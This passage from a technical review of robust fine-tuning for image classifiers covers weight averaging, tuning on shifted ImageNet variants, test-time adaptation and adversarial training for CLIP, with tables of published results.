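The best value of $\alpha$ also depends on the number of labelled images. When Wortsman and colleagues trained only the final layer, the best mixes stayed close to the zero-shot model with one image per class, and larger values of $\alpha$ worked better as the training set grew.

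Choosing the penalty strength takes more compute, since every value needs its own training run. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues varied the strength of TRACER's distillation from 0.1 to 10 and found that values between about 1 and 2 gave the best balance. Stronger distillation improved calibration but lowered ID accuracy. A team without labelled data from the shifted distribution can choose the strongest penalty that keeps ID accuracy within one percentage point of plain fine-tuning.

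The energy gap offers a second check that needs no labels. It was smaller for the more robust methods in Nam and colleagues' comparison, so it can help a team choose between two settings with equal ID accuracy. Minimising the gap alone would be pointless, because it is smallest for an untrained model.

### When averaging fails

Averaging is most certain to fail when the models do not share a starting point. Two CLIP models of the same size from different pretraining runs do not, even though their weight files have matching names and shapes. Very aggressive fine-tuning is a subtler risk, because the linear approximation gets worse as the weights move further. At a high enough learning rate, the averaged model can be less accurate than either of the models that went into it. Wortsman and colleagues did not reach that point with CLIP ViT-B/16 at a learning rate of $3 \cdot 10^{-5}$. At that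 rate, plain fine-tuning lost much of the model's robustness, but averaging still removed the trade-off.

A team can test whether the two endpoint models are linearly connected by scoring the interpolated model at about ten values of $\alpha$, using only ID images. If any score falls below the straight line between the endpoints' scores, the models are not linearly connected. The team can fix this by repeating the fine-tuning with a lower learning rate or for fewer steps.

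WiSE-FT needs a starting model that can already do the task, and a network with a new random final layer cannot. For a transformer with supervised pretraining on Google's JFT images, Wortsman and colleagues built this layer by matching the pretraining classes to ImageNet's by hand. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the averaged model was 2.2 points better under shift than the fine-tuned model and within 0.2 points of it on ImageNet. If the classes can't be matched, a linear probe on the frozen encoder can serve as $\theta_0$, as long as full fine-tuning also starts from it.

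The class order must match too. The WiSE-FT sample code checks that both files contain the same parameter names, but this check would pass even if class 1 meant "banana" in one file and "chair" in the other.

### What each method costs

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues timed three methods on CLIP ViT-B/16 using one Nvidia H100. An epoch on ImageNet took about 16 minutes with plain fine-tuning, 22 with TRACER and 29 with CaRot. Over ten epochs, TRACER adds about an hour and CaRot a little over two. The other entries below follow from how the methods work.

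| Method | Extra cost in training | Extra cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| L2-SP, SPD | a stored copy of the starting weights and little extra time | none |
| TPGM | a stored copy, plus passes over held-out images to learn the limits | none |
| FLYP | training the text encoder as well | none |
| Fixed distillation, Lipsum-FT | a pass through the frozen model for every batch | none |
| TRACER | 1.38 times the time of plain fine-tuning | none |
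| CaRot | 1.81 times the time of plain fine-tuning | none |
| WiSE-FT | none | one averaging step and a validation run for each $\alpha$ |
| Model soup | one full training run per model | a validation run for each candidate |

A soup takes little extra compute if the team has already trained the models in a hyperparameter search and kept their weights. WiSE-FT models and soups both run as fast as a single network. WiSE-FT is the natural first step for a CLIP model, since a team can apply it to a model it has already fine-tuned if it still has the original weights.

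## Adapting a model to shifted images

Penalties and weight averaging protect a model against shifts the team has not yet seen. Once images from the new camera, site or style arrive, the team can also train on them. This usually raises accuracy on that kind of image, but it is still fine-tuning, so the model can lose accuracy on other shifts and on the original images.

### Tuning on one shift and testing on the others

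Hwang and colleagues built ImageNet-RIB, the Robustness Inheritance Benchmark, to measure these side effects. Each of eight shifted versions of ImageNet serves in turn as the tuning set, with the other seven as test sets. The improvement score and the mRI used earlier come from this benchmark. The models already have an ImageNet classifier, so they need no new final layer. In the main experiments, training lasts ten epochs with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001.

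The table shows three of the eight rounds of full fine-tuning. The model is a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet with AugReg, a recipe of strong data augmentation and regularisation. Each entry is the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test set | Tuned on ImageNet-R | Tuned on ObjectNet | Tuned on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | −7.2 | −4.2 | −5.3 |
| ImageNet-A | +5.9 | +9.9 | −1.1 |
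| ImageNet-R | tuning set | −1.7 | −1.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +18.7 | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| ObjectNet | −1.0 | tuning set | −5.3 |
| ImageNet-Cartoon | −4.9 | −10.6 | +26.0 |
| ImageNet-Drawing | +12.3 | −5.5 | +31.1 |
| ImageNet-C | −4.0 | −3.7 | tuning set |
| Improvement score | +2.8 | −2.7 | +5.9 |

Training on renditions (ImageNet-R) made the model much better at sketches and drawings but worse at ordinary photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 79.2% to 69.8%. Some of the gain on sketches may come from pictures that appear in both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Training on ObjectNet's unusual viewpoints improved accuracy only on ImageNet-A, whose photographs are also awkward, and lowered it on the other six sets.

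The high score for ImageNet-C comes entirely from the cartoon and drawing sets, which reuse the same pictures. On the five sets with different pictures, accuracy fell by 3.1 points on average. A team that augments its training set with noise and blur should therefore test on new pictures as well as new corruptions.

### Penalties from continual learning

Continual learning is the study of how to train a network on new tasks without losing the old ones. Hwang and colleagues borrowed two of its penalties. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) resembles L2-SP but gives each weight its own strength:

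$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

$F_i$, the Fisher information, is the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities with respect to weight $i$. When $F_i$ is large, a small change in the weight would change the predictions a lot, so the penalty keeps that weight close to its starting value. Weights that hardly affect the old predictions can move freely. If every $F_i$ were equal, EWC would be the same as L2-SP.

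Learning without forgetting (LwF) restrains the outputs instead of the weights, through distillation from the starting model on the new images:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the tuned model's class probabilities differ from the starting model's. LwF needs no images from the old task.

The next table gives the mRI for nine methods on two ViT-B/16 models. The second was pretrained on LAION-2B and then trained on ImageNet. The soup is an equal average of the starting model and three tuned models, one tuned in the ordinary way, one with EWC and one with LwF.

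| Method | ImageNet-1K with AugReg | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −38.1 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −3.6 |
| Visual prompt | −4.5 | −8.2 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −37.1 |
| EWC | +2.8 | −12.5 |
| LwF | +3.1 | −33.9 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | −21.6 |
| Soup with EWC and LwF | +3.9 | −17.9 |

On the ImageNet-1K model, both penalties more than doubled the gain from full fine-tuning, and averaging with the starting weights did even better. After tuning on ImageNet-R, WiSE-FT kept most of the gain on sketches (+16.7 points) and improved slightly on ImageNet-V2, where full fine-tuning had lost 7.2 points. The soup beat WiSE-FT by only 0.3 points, both in the first run and in a repeat with three random seeds, where each score had a standard error of about 0.1.

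The mRI doesn't measure how well a model learned its tuning set, so it favours methods that barely change the model. The starting model classified 38.0% of ImageNet-R images correctly. Tuning on those images raised this to only 41.8% with LoRA, compared with 71.2% with WiSE-FT and 98.4% with full fine-tuning. LoRA barely adapted the model, so its small positive mRI is little evidence of whether it can adapt a model safely.

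A visual prompt is a single learned pattern $v$ that the user adds to every image while the network stays frozen, so the model classifies $x + v$ instead of $x$. *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues, 2022) trains a border 30 pixels wide, which has about 70,000 adjustable values on a 224 by 224 image. With CLIP, the prompt raised mean accuracy on 12 data sets from 54.2% to 78.2%. On tissue images from unseen hospitals, it reached 89.8%, compared with 83.3% for full fine-tuning.

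Hwang and colleagues attribute their much worse result to the classifier, since Bahng and colleagues kept CLIP's text classifier and the ImageNet-RIB models used a fixed ImageNet layer. The choice of task probably matters too. Most of the prompt's gains on CLIP came from tasks where the model had been weak, such as street numbers (5.1% to 88.4%), and the prompt barely helped on scenes (60.0% to 60.6%).

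### The collapse of contrastively pretrained models

Before tuning, the LAION-2B model had the highest mean accuracy on the eight sets, at 61.5%, but this fell to 23.4% after tuning. The accuracy of the model trained only on ImageNet rose from 42.7% to 44.0%. A model pretrained on OpenAI's image–text pairs lost 38.0 points. No supervised model lost nearly as much, although a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K with AugReg lost 5.5 points.

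The loss also grew with the amount of contrastive pretraining data. CLIP ViT-B/32 models with class-name classifiers lost 7.3 points after pretraining on 100 million LAION pairs, 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after two billion. They ended at about 31%, 19% and 16%, reversing their starting order. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the strongest pretrained model is not necessarily the best to fine-tune.

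That conclusion depends heavily on the training set-up. When they replaced SGD with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, which is typical for CLIP, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points of accuracy instead of 38.1 and still learned 99.7% of its tuning images. Subtracting that loss from its starting accuracy gives about 57%, compared with about 44% for the model trained only on ImageNet and 56% for the ImageNet-21K model. The two contrastively pretrained models still lost the most, but the LAION-2B model no longer ended lower than the others. AdamW at 0.001 was worse than SGD for every model. As in Mrabah and colleagues' experiments, the size of the training steps mattered more than the choice of optimiser.

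Hwang and colleagues tested several explanations for the collapse under SGD:

- **Overfitting.** The contrastively pretrained models learned their tuning sets more slowly than the ImageNet-21K model but lost accuracy under shift early in training.
- **Unusual styles in the tuning images.** Tuning on ImageNet's own validation photographs also cost the LAION-2B model 32.5 points on ImageNet-R and 28.9 on ImageNet-A.
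- **The contrastive method itself.** ResNet-50 CLIP models pretrained on 12 to 15 million pairs lost only 2.6 to 7.1 points. This is weak evidence, because these models averaged about 15% and 21% before tuning and had little to lose.
- **A single vulnerable layer.** One layer in the sixth transformer block changed more than its neighbours, but freezing it made the loss larger (50.1 points).
- **The size of the tuning set.** A LAION-2B CLIP model tuned on fewer ImageNet images per class did worse on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, and changing the learning rate or the number of epochs did not remove the effect.

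They regard dataset size as a major factor. But the LAION-2B model lost 46.9 points after tuning on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 51,000 images, and 39.4 points after tuning on ImageNet-V2, which has 10,000, so size cannot be the whole cause. They do not determine the mechanism.

Averaging the starting and tuned weights equally, the default setting, did not restore the collapsed models' accuracy. For the LAION-2B model, the equal mix averaged 39.9% under shift, below the 42.5% midway between the two models' own scores, apparently because the weights had moved too far for averaging to work. With only a tenth of the tuned weights in the mix, the drop in accuracy under shift shrank to 2.4 points, though Hwang and colleagues chose that share using the test sets. LoRA did not prevent the collapse either. It lost 52.5 points on the LAION-2B model with a class-name classifier, more than full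 fine-tuning did.

### Tuning one block of layers

A team with a small labelled set from the new source may do better by tuning only part of the network. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a large source set, then tuned one block of layers at a time on a small labelled target set, with the rest frozen. They grouped seven shifts by where the change occurs. Input-level shifts alter the pixels, feature-level shifts bring new subtypes of the same classes, and output-level shifts alter how features relate to labels. The table gives percentage accuracy on the target data.

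| Shift | Level | Best part to tune | No tuning | All layers | Best part | Auto-RGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) | input | first block | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-C (corruptions) | input | first block | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | 51.2 |
| Living-17 (other animals) | feature | middle block | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 (other objects) | feature | middle block | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
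| CIFAR-Flip (renumbered classes) | output | last layer | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | 87.7 |
| Waterbirds (bird and background) | output | last layer | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| CelebA (hair colour and gender) | output | last layer | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | 82.2 |

A two-layer network shows why it matters which layer is changed. Let the output be $v^\top \phi(Bx)$, where $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero. If a corruption turns every input $x$ into $Ax$ and $A$ is invertible, changing the first layer from $B$ to $BA^{-1}$ undoes it exactly. Changing only the last layer may not work, because the frozen first layer can discard information that the last layer needs. If the inputs stay the same but every correct output changes sign, replacing $v$ with $-v$ solves the problem. Changing only the first layer fails when all the numbers in $v$ are positive, since the output can then never be negative.

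Lee and colleagues also proved that, for some shifts and small target sets, tuning the first layer reaches zero error while full fine-tuning does not. Full fine-tuning also changes the last layer, which causes the kind of feature distortion described earlier.

Tuning only the best single part of the model beat full fine-tuning by 2.8 points on average, but the gain was under one point on two of the seven shifts. The largest gain came from CIFAR-Flip, which changes what the labels mean and so is not a distribution shift in the sense used here. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the advantage of tuning the first block shrank as the target set grew. The experiments measured accuracy only on the target data, so they do not show how much accuracy the tuned models kept on the source images.

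The same pattern held for a CLIP ViT-B/16. On tissue images from a new hospital, where staining and lighting differ, tuning only the input embedding layer gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for tuning the whole network. On satellite images from other regions, tuning the last three attention blocks gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9%.

Choosing the block by trial requires held-out target labels and one tuning run per block. Lee and colleagues therefore tested two automatic rules. Auto-RGN divides the size of each weight tensor's gradient by the size of its weights, and gives tensors with a higher ratio a higher learning rate. It needs one run and never did worse than full fine-tuning, but it gained only 0.8 points on average and nothing on Waterbirds and CelebA. Auto-SNR freezes tensors with noisy gradients. It scored 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip, compared with 85.9% for full fine-tuning.

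### Test-time adaptation without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a model on the unlabelled images it meets in use. Tent, the best-known method, relies on the normalisation layers found throughout a network. Such a layer rescales each feature $z$ as

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

In ordinary use, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the training images. Tent replaces them with the values from the current batch of test images, which corrects for changes such as darker pictures. It then computes the model's class probabilities $p_k$ for each image and their entropy,

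$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is high when a model's predicted probability is spread across classes. For three classes, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90, while 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 have an entropy of 0.39. Tent takes one gradient step to lower the batch's average entropy, changing only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and keeps the updated values for the next batch.

The method rests on the assumption that confident predictions are more often right. Its weaknesses follow from these steps:

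- **Small batches.** A few images give poor estimates of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the gradient is noisy.
- **Class imbalance.** If a wildlife camera sends a hundred deer in a row, the batch statistics describe deer instead of the new camera. Predicting "deer" for everything also gives very low entropy.
- **Mixed shifts.** When foggy and noisy pictures arrive together, one set of statistics fits neither.
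- **Forgetting.** Nothing in the entropy refers to the original images, so small errors can accumulate until the model is worse on them too.

Transformers usually normalise each image separately, which removes the problems with batch statistics, but lowering entropy can still push all predictions towards one class.

Lee and colleagues showed that accumulated updates can severely reduce accuracy with MEMO, a method that minimises the entropy of the average prediction over several altered copies of one image. Their network's accuracy on ImageNet-C was 46.5% without adaptation and 47.8% when they updated all layers and reset them after every image. Updating all layers without resetting them reduced accuracy to 1.8%, whereas updating only the first block without resetting it raised accuracy to 49.0%.

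### Recent results on CLIP

Later methods for CLIP rarely change the image encoder. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 23 of them on the same ViT-B/16 with shared code. It divides the methods into those that update parameters, those that keep a record of earlier test images, and those that change only how the model makes a prediction for the current image. The table gives results for a selection of them, in per cent.

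| Method | What changes during use | ImageNet | Four natural shifts | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | nothing | 66.7 | 57.2 | 25.5 |
| TPT | words of the prompt, as learned vectors | 68.9 | 59.9 | 25.6 |
| R-TPT | the prompt, with protection against attack | 68.7 | 59.6 | 4.5 |
| TPS | text features of each class | 70.3 | 63.0 | 27.4 |
| BATCLIP | normalisation or encoder weights | 66.9 | 57.5 | 30.9 |
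| DoTA | running statistics for each class | 70.7 | 62.5 | 25.8 |
| BCA | running class estimates and frequencies | 68.1 | 57.6 | 3.9 |
| ZERO | a vote over altered copies of the image | 68.9 | 60.9 | 23.0 |

No method was best on every kind of shift. TPS gained 5.8 points on natural shifts but only 1.9 on corruptions, while BATCLIP gained 5.4 points on corruptions and almost nothing on natural shifts. On corruptions, seven of the 23 methods did worse than the unadapted model, and BCA and R-TPT nearly stopped working.

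In a test by Huang and colleagues, using twenty update steps per image instead of one raised TPT's accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times as long. Adding more altered copies of each image gave about the same gain with a single step, and discarding the copies on which the model was unsure added another three points. ZERO does no training but still beat TPT on the natural shifts. Methods that carried parameter updates from image to image collapsed unless the researchers reset the parameters periodically, as MEMO had.

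*What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) reports that, over all test images, low entropy separates altered copies that lead to the correct class from those that do not. But on the mistakes that a better choice of copies could correct, the paper finds that entropy does no better than chance. Variants of the entropy score may therefore add little.

The ImageNet column in the table shows accuracy while each method processes ImageNet pictures, not how well a model does on ordinary pictures after a week of adapting to fog. For methods that keep updates or records, a team has to test that separately.

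### Choosing a method by what is available

Even a few hundred labelled target images usually make supervised tuning the best choice. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, tuning with labels raised accuracy by up to 30 points and adaptation without labels raised it by up to 8, although the two tests averaged over different corruptions.

Besides held-out target images, the team should keep the original in-distribution (ID) test set and at least two unrelated shifted sets to detect losses in accuracy. It should then compare tuning the last layer alone, an early block alone, a late block alone and the whole network, using a low learning rate such as 0.00001 with AdamW for CLIP. The team should try the early block first if the images are damaged, and the last layer first, tuned on a balanced set, if a background or attribute misleads the model.

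Next, the team averages the chosen model with the starting one. If a share $q$ of the pictures in use will come from the new source, the mix to choose is the one with the highest

$$(1-q)\,\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{old}} + q\,\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}}$$

on validation images. If the old pictures will never return, $q$ is 1 and forgetting them costs nothing.

If the team has only unlabelled target images, it should still label a small test sample, because it cannot otherwise tell whether adaptation helped. For CLIP, methods that leave the weights alone or reset them after every image are the safest to try first. The test should present images in the order and batch size of real use, since shuffling hides the effect of long runs of one class, such as a hundred deer images in a row. The team should then run the original ID images through the adapted model to check whether it has lost accuracy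 on them. In use, the team can track the share of predictions that go to each class and return to the unadapted model if one class suddenly dominates.

A team with no target images can still use the class names. Wallingford, Ramanujan and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Priming for Sample-Efficient Adaptation*, search CLIP's pretraining data for captions that contain each class name and discard images that CLIP assigns to another class. They average the features of the remaining images to build a second classifier and mix it with the one built from the class names. This raised accuracy from 68.3% to 70.8% on ImageNet and by an average of 3.8 points on six other data sets, with the largest gain on flowers (8.2 points) and almost none on food (0.1).

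If unlabelled target images arrive later, Neural Priming can keep only the ten pretraining images most similar to each of them, which added a further 1.1 points on average under distribution shift. The method needs a searchable copy of the pretraining data, so it suits models trained on LAION but not OpenAI's CLIP.

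## Testing and training for adversarial robustness

Chopra and colleagues' comparison showed that robustness to natural distribution shift does not carry over to adversarial attacks. A team that expects attacks therefore needs separate tests for them and usually separate training.

### The attack budget and projected gradient descent

Most tests of classifiers apply the attacker's limit $\epsilon$, also called the attack budget, to the largest change in any single colour value:

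$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

This covers faint changes spread over the whole image, but not large changes to a few pixels, such as when an attacker puts a bright sticker on an object.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches within the budget by repeating one step:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(x+\delta^{(t)}, y)\big)\right)$$

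The sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value increases the loss. The attack moves every value by $\alpha$ in that direction, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ limits the total change in each value to at most $\epsilon$. Li and colleagues used $\epsilon = 1/255$, $\alpha = 0.25/255$ and 15 steps. A colour value can reach the limit in four steps, and the others allow corrections as the gradient changes.

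A linear model shows why such small changes matter. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 image, scaled from 0 to 1, and every weight is 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who can change each value by up to 4/255 can lower the score by 2.36 by moving every value in the harmful direction. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically changes the score by 0.006, almost 400 times less. Good accuracy on noisy images is therefore little evidence of resistance to attack.

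### Why AutoAttack is used to check results

Measured adversarial accuracy is only an upper limit, because a better search might change predictions that PGD could not. PGD can fail because it takes too few steps, uses the wrong step size, or has an uninformative gradient. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of class $k$ is $p_k$ for a wrong class and $p_k - 1$ for the correct one, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability. When a model is almost certain of the correct class, these gradients are all close to zero. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 100 therefore can make it look far more robust to PGD without changing any of its predictions.

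AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, reduces this risk by combining four attacks:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the usual loss, with a step size that adjusts itself.
- **APGD-DLR** uses a loss built from a ratio of score differences, so multiplying all the scores has no effect on it.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that takes an image across the boundary to another class.
- **Square** changes square patches at random and keeps those that help, using only the model's output and no gradients.

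An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The combined accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images. If a model classifies 40 of 100 images correctly under one attack and 45 under another, it may classify only 30 correctly under both.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran each attack separately on undefended CLIP and averaged the results over 16 data sets. With perturbations of up to 4/255, both versions of APGD reduced accuracy to 0.0%, but Square reduced it only to 17.6% and FAB to 27.7%. Testing with FAB alone would have made an undefended model look considerably robust.

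### Strong and weak features

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras and colleagues argued that accuracy and adversarial robustness can conflict because of the data, however well one trains the model. Their example has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and two kinds of feature. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Many weak features each carry a little information:

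$$x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

Take $p = 0.95$, $\eta = 0.03$ and $d = 10{,}000$. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches $y$ 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore favour the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move the average of the weak features from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the more accurate classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is still close to $+1$ or $-1$, so the less accurate classifier is still right 95% of the time.

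The conflict applies to every classifier on these data. An attacked image of class $+1$ has a strong feature that points to $+1$ and weak features that point to $-1$. An unaltered image of class $-1$ whose strong feature happens to be wrong looks the same. A very accurate classifier must answer $-1$ on the unaltered image, and so it also answers $-1$ on the attacked one. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the ordinary error is at most $a$ and the budget is at least $2\eta$, adversarial accuracy is at most

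$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,a$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% adversarial accuracy.

Real images need not behave like this. People classify photographs accurately and tiny changes seldom fool them, so many tasks must have features that are both accurate and hard to attack. The argument shows that a trade-off can come from the data, but not how large it is for any particular image collection.

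### Adversarial accuracy during ordinary fine-tuning

Li and colleagues measured how the trade-off develops in a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They fine-tuned it without adversarial images, using seven methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256, CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds).

Adversarial accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, so it had to start near zero, when the new parameters were untrained. On Caltech-256, it peaked early, then fell until changing each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range could overturn about eight in nine correct predictions. Adversarial accuracy fell slightly more slowly with LoRA and adapters than with full fine-tuning and BitFit.

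Adversarial accuracy fell sharply over the last 10 points of ID accuracy on Caltech-256 and the bird and dog datasets, but stayed fairly stable over the last two points on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to task difficulty, since ImageNet-21k already covers CIFAR-10's ten classes, while telling bird species apart requires fine detail that an attacker can easily disturb. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the experiments did not test it because they measured accuracy, not which features the network used.

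The table gives the area under each method's Pareto frontier (larger is better). Compacter is an adapter that builds its matrices from smaller ones to save parameters, and (IA)³ learns numbers that rescale the network's internal features.

| Method | Share of weights trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.13% | **0.21** | **0.10** | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
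| Compacter | 0.07% | 0.09 | 0.06 | **0.34** | **0.15** | **0.09** |
| (IA)³ | 0.07% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 1.19% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | 2.03% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

BitFit was clearly best on the two CIFAR sets. Compacter had the largest area on the three harder sets, but it led BitFit by only 0.01 on each, which is too little to separate them without repeated runs. By these figures, Compacter was 24% above the average method on Caltech-256 and 57.5% above it on Dogs. Li and colleagues' text swaps these two percentages, and their abstract also gives 57.5% for Caltech-256.

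The table only weakly supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that updating the attention layers suits complex tasks. LoRA and the standard adapter also work in or around the attention layers, yet both did worse than BitFit, which changes only biases, on all three harder sets. BitFit came first or second on every set, so it is the safest of the seven methods for a team that cannot test several.

The differences also have limited practical value. Li and colleagues used a 15-step PGD attack at 1/255, a quarter of the budget at which CLIP models without adversarial training score zero, and did not check the results with AutoAttack.

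### An error in the toy model

Li and colleagues also adapted Tsipras and colleagues' example to fine-tuning, to explain why the number of trained weights should matter. The pretrained classifier gives each of the $d$ weak features a weight of $1/d$. Fine-tuning adds another $1/d$ to $k$ of those weights. They ask how strong the weak features must be for 99% accuracy and derive

$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}$$

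so that training more weights would let the model succeed with weaker features, which are easier to attack.

The derivation treats the $k$ updated features as if they were new and independent of the original $d$, but they are the same features with doubled weights. With the weights as written, the classifier's score has a mean of $\eta(d+k)/d$. Its variance has a contribution of $4/d^2$ from each of the $k$ doubled features and $1/d^2$ from each of the others, which adds up to $(d+3k)/d^2$ instead of $(d+k)/d^2$. The condition becomes

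$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33\,\sqrt{d+3k}}{d+k}$$

At $k = d$, which represents full fine-tuning, the requirement is $2.33/\sqrt{d}$, the same as without fine-tuning, because doubling every weight leaves the sign of the score unchanged and so gives the same classifier. For $k$ between 0 and $d$, the requirement is up to 6% higher, because unequal weights combine equally informative features less efficiently.

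The toy model therefore gives no reason to expect full fine-tuning to be more vulnerable. The measured curves and areas are still valid because they do not depend on the toy model.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst version the attacker can find:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

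Adversarial training reruns the attack for every batch because the model keeps changing. With ten PGD steps, each batch needs about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

TRADES, a 2019 method by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, makes the trade-off adjustable. It splits the error under attack into natural error, the share of images the model gets wrong without an attack, and boundary error, the share it gets right but an attacker can push into another class. For the plainly fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, natural error is 25.1% and boundary error is 74.9%. For TeCoA, they are 47.5% and 28.1%. TeCoA protects many images that were close to a boundary, but it misclassifies many more images without an attack than the plainly fine-tuned model does.

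TRADES has one term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on unaltered images. The second term penalises any change in the predicted probabilities under attack, whether or not the prediction was correct. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training, and larger values trade accuracy on unaltered images for stability under attack.

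### TeCoA and FARE for CLIP

TeCoA (2023) applies adversarial training to CLIP's image encoder and keeps the text encoder frozen. The attack perturbs an image so that its features move away from the text embedding of its class, and training moves them back. Because the text encoder is frozen, the model can still classify data sets it was not tuned on, with some resistance to attack on those too.

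FARE (2024) uses neither labels nor sentences. It trains the encoder so that the features of an attacked image stay close to those that the original encoder $F_{\theta_0}$ gives the unaltered image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|F_\theta(x+\delta) - F_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2^2\right]$$

The attacker can leave the image unchanged, so FARE's loss also limits how far the features of unaltered images move from CLIP's original features. Other systems that use CLIP's features can therefore adopt the tuned encoder without retraining. FARE does not train on ImageNet's class labels, so its ID accuracy should be compared with the zero-shot model's 63.4%, not with the 74.9% of plain fine-tuning.

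The wording of the sentences used to represent classes affects both training and testing. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked images from six ImageNet animal classes by lowering their similarity to "A photo of a {label}". The attack lowered that similarity for every image, but it lowered similarity to richer descriptions written by a language model for only 64.8% of the images. When the researchers also compared parts of each image separately, similarity fell for only 28.6%.

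Their method averages several descriptions per class when it creates the training attacks, and they report at least 3.85 points more adversarial accuracy than earlier methods on 15 data sets. They call the method SAFT, but it is unrelated to the SAFT that selects weights by their gradients. A team whose classifier averages several sentences per class should attack that averaged classifier, because an attack based on only one sentence may make the model look more robust than it is.

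### A 2026 comparison and GRACE

Chopra and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with several adversarial methods, using ten PGD steps at 4/255 in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The fourth column averages three results under attack: one on ImageNet, one on the three shifted sets and one on eight data sets with other classes. The last column is the adversarial average they reported, which also counts some unattacked images, as explained earlier.

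| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet under attack | Mean under attack | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.95 |
| FARE | 47.38 | 13.94 | 15.19 | 13.43 |
| LAAT | 55.46 | 21.54 | 19.08 | 17.90 |
| TeCoA | 52.54 | 24.40 | 20.81 | 17.48 |
| PMG-AFT | 58.20 | 26.80 | 22.56 | 19.57 |
| GRACE | 74.21 | 25.44 | 22.36 | 22.44 |

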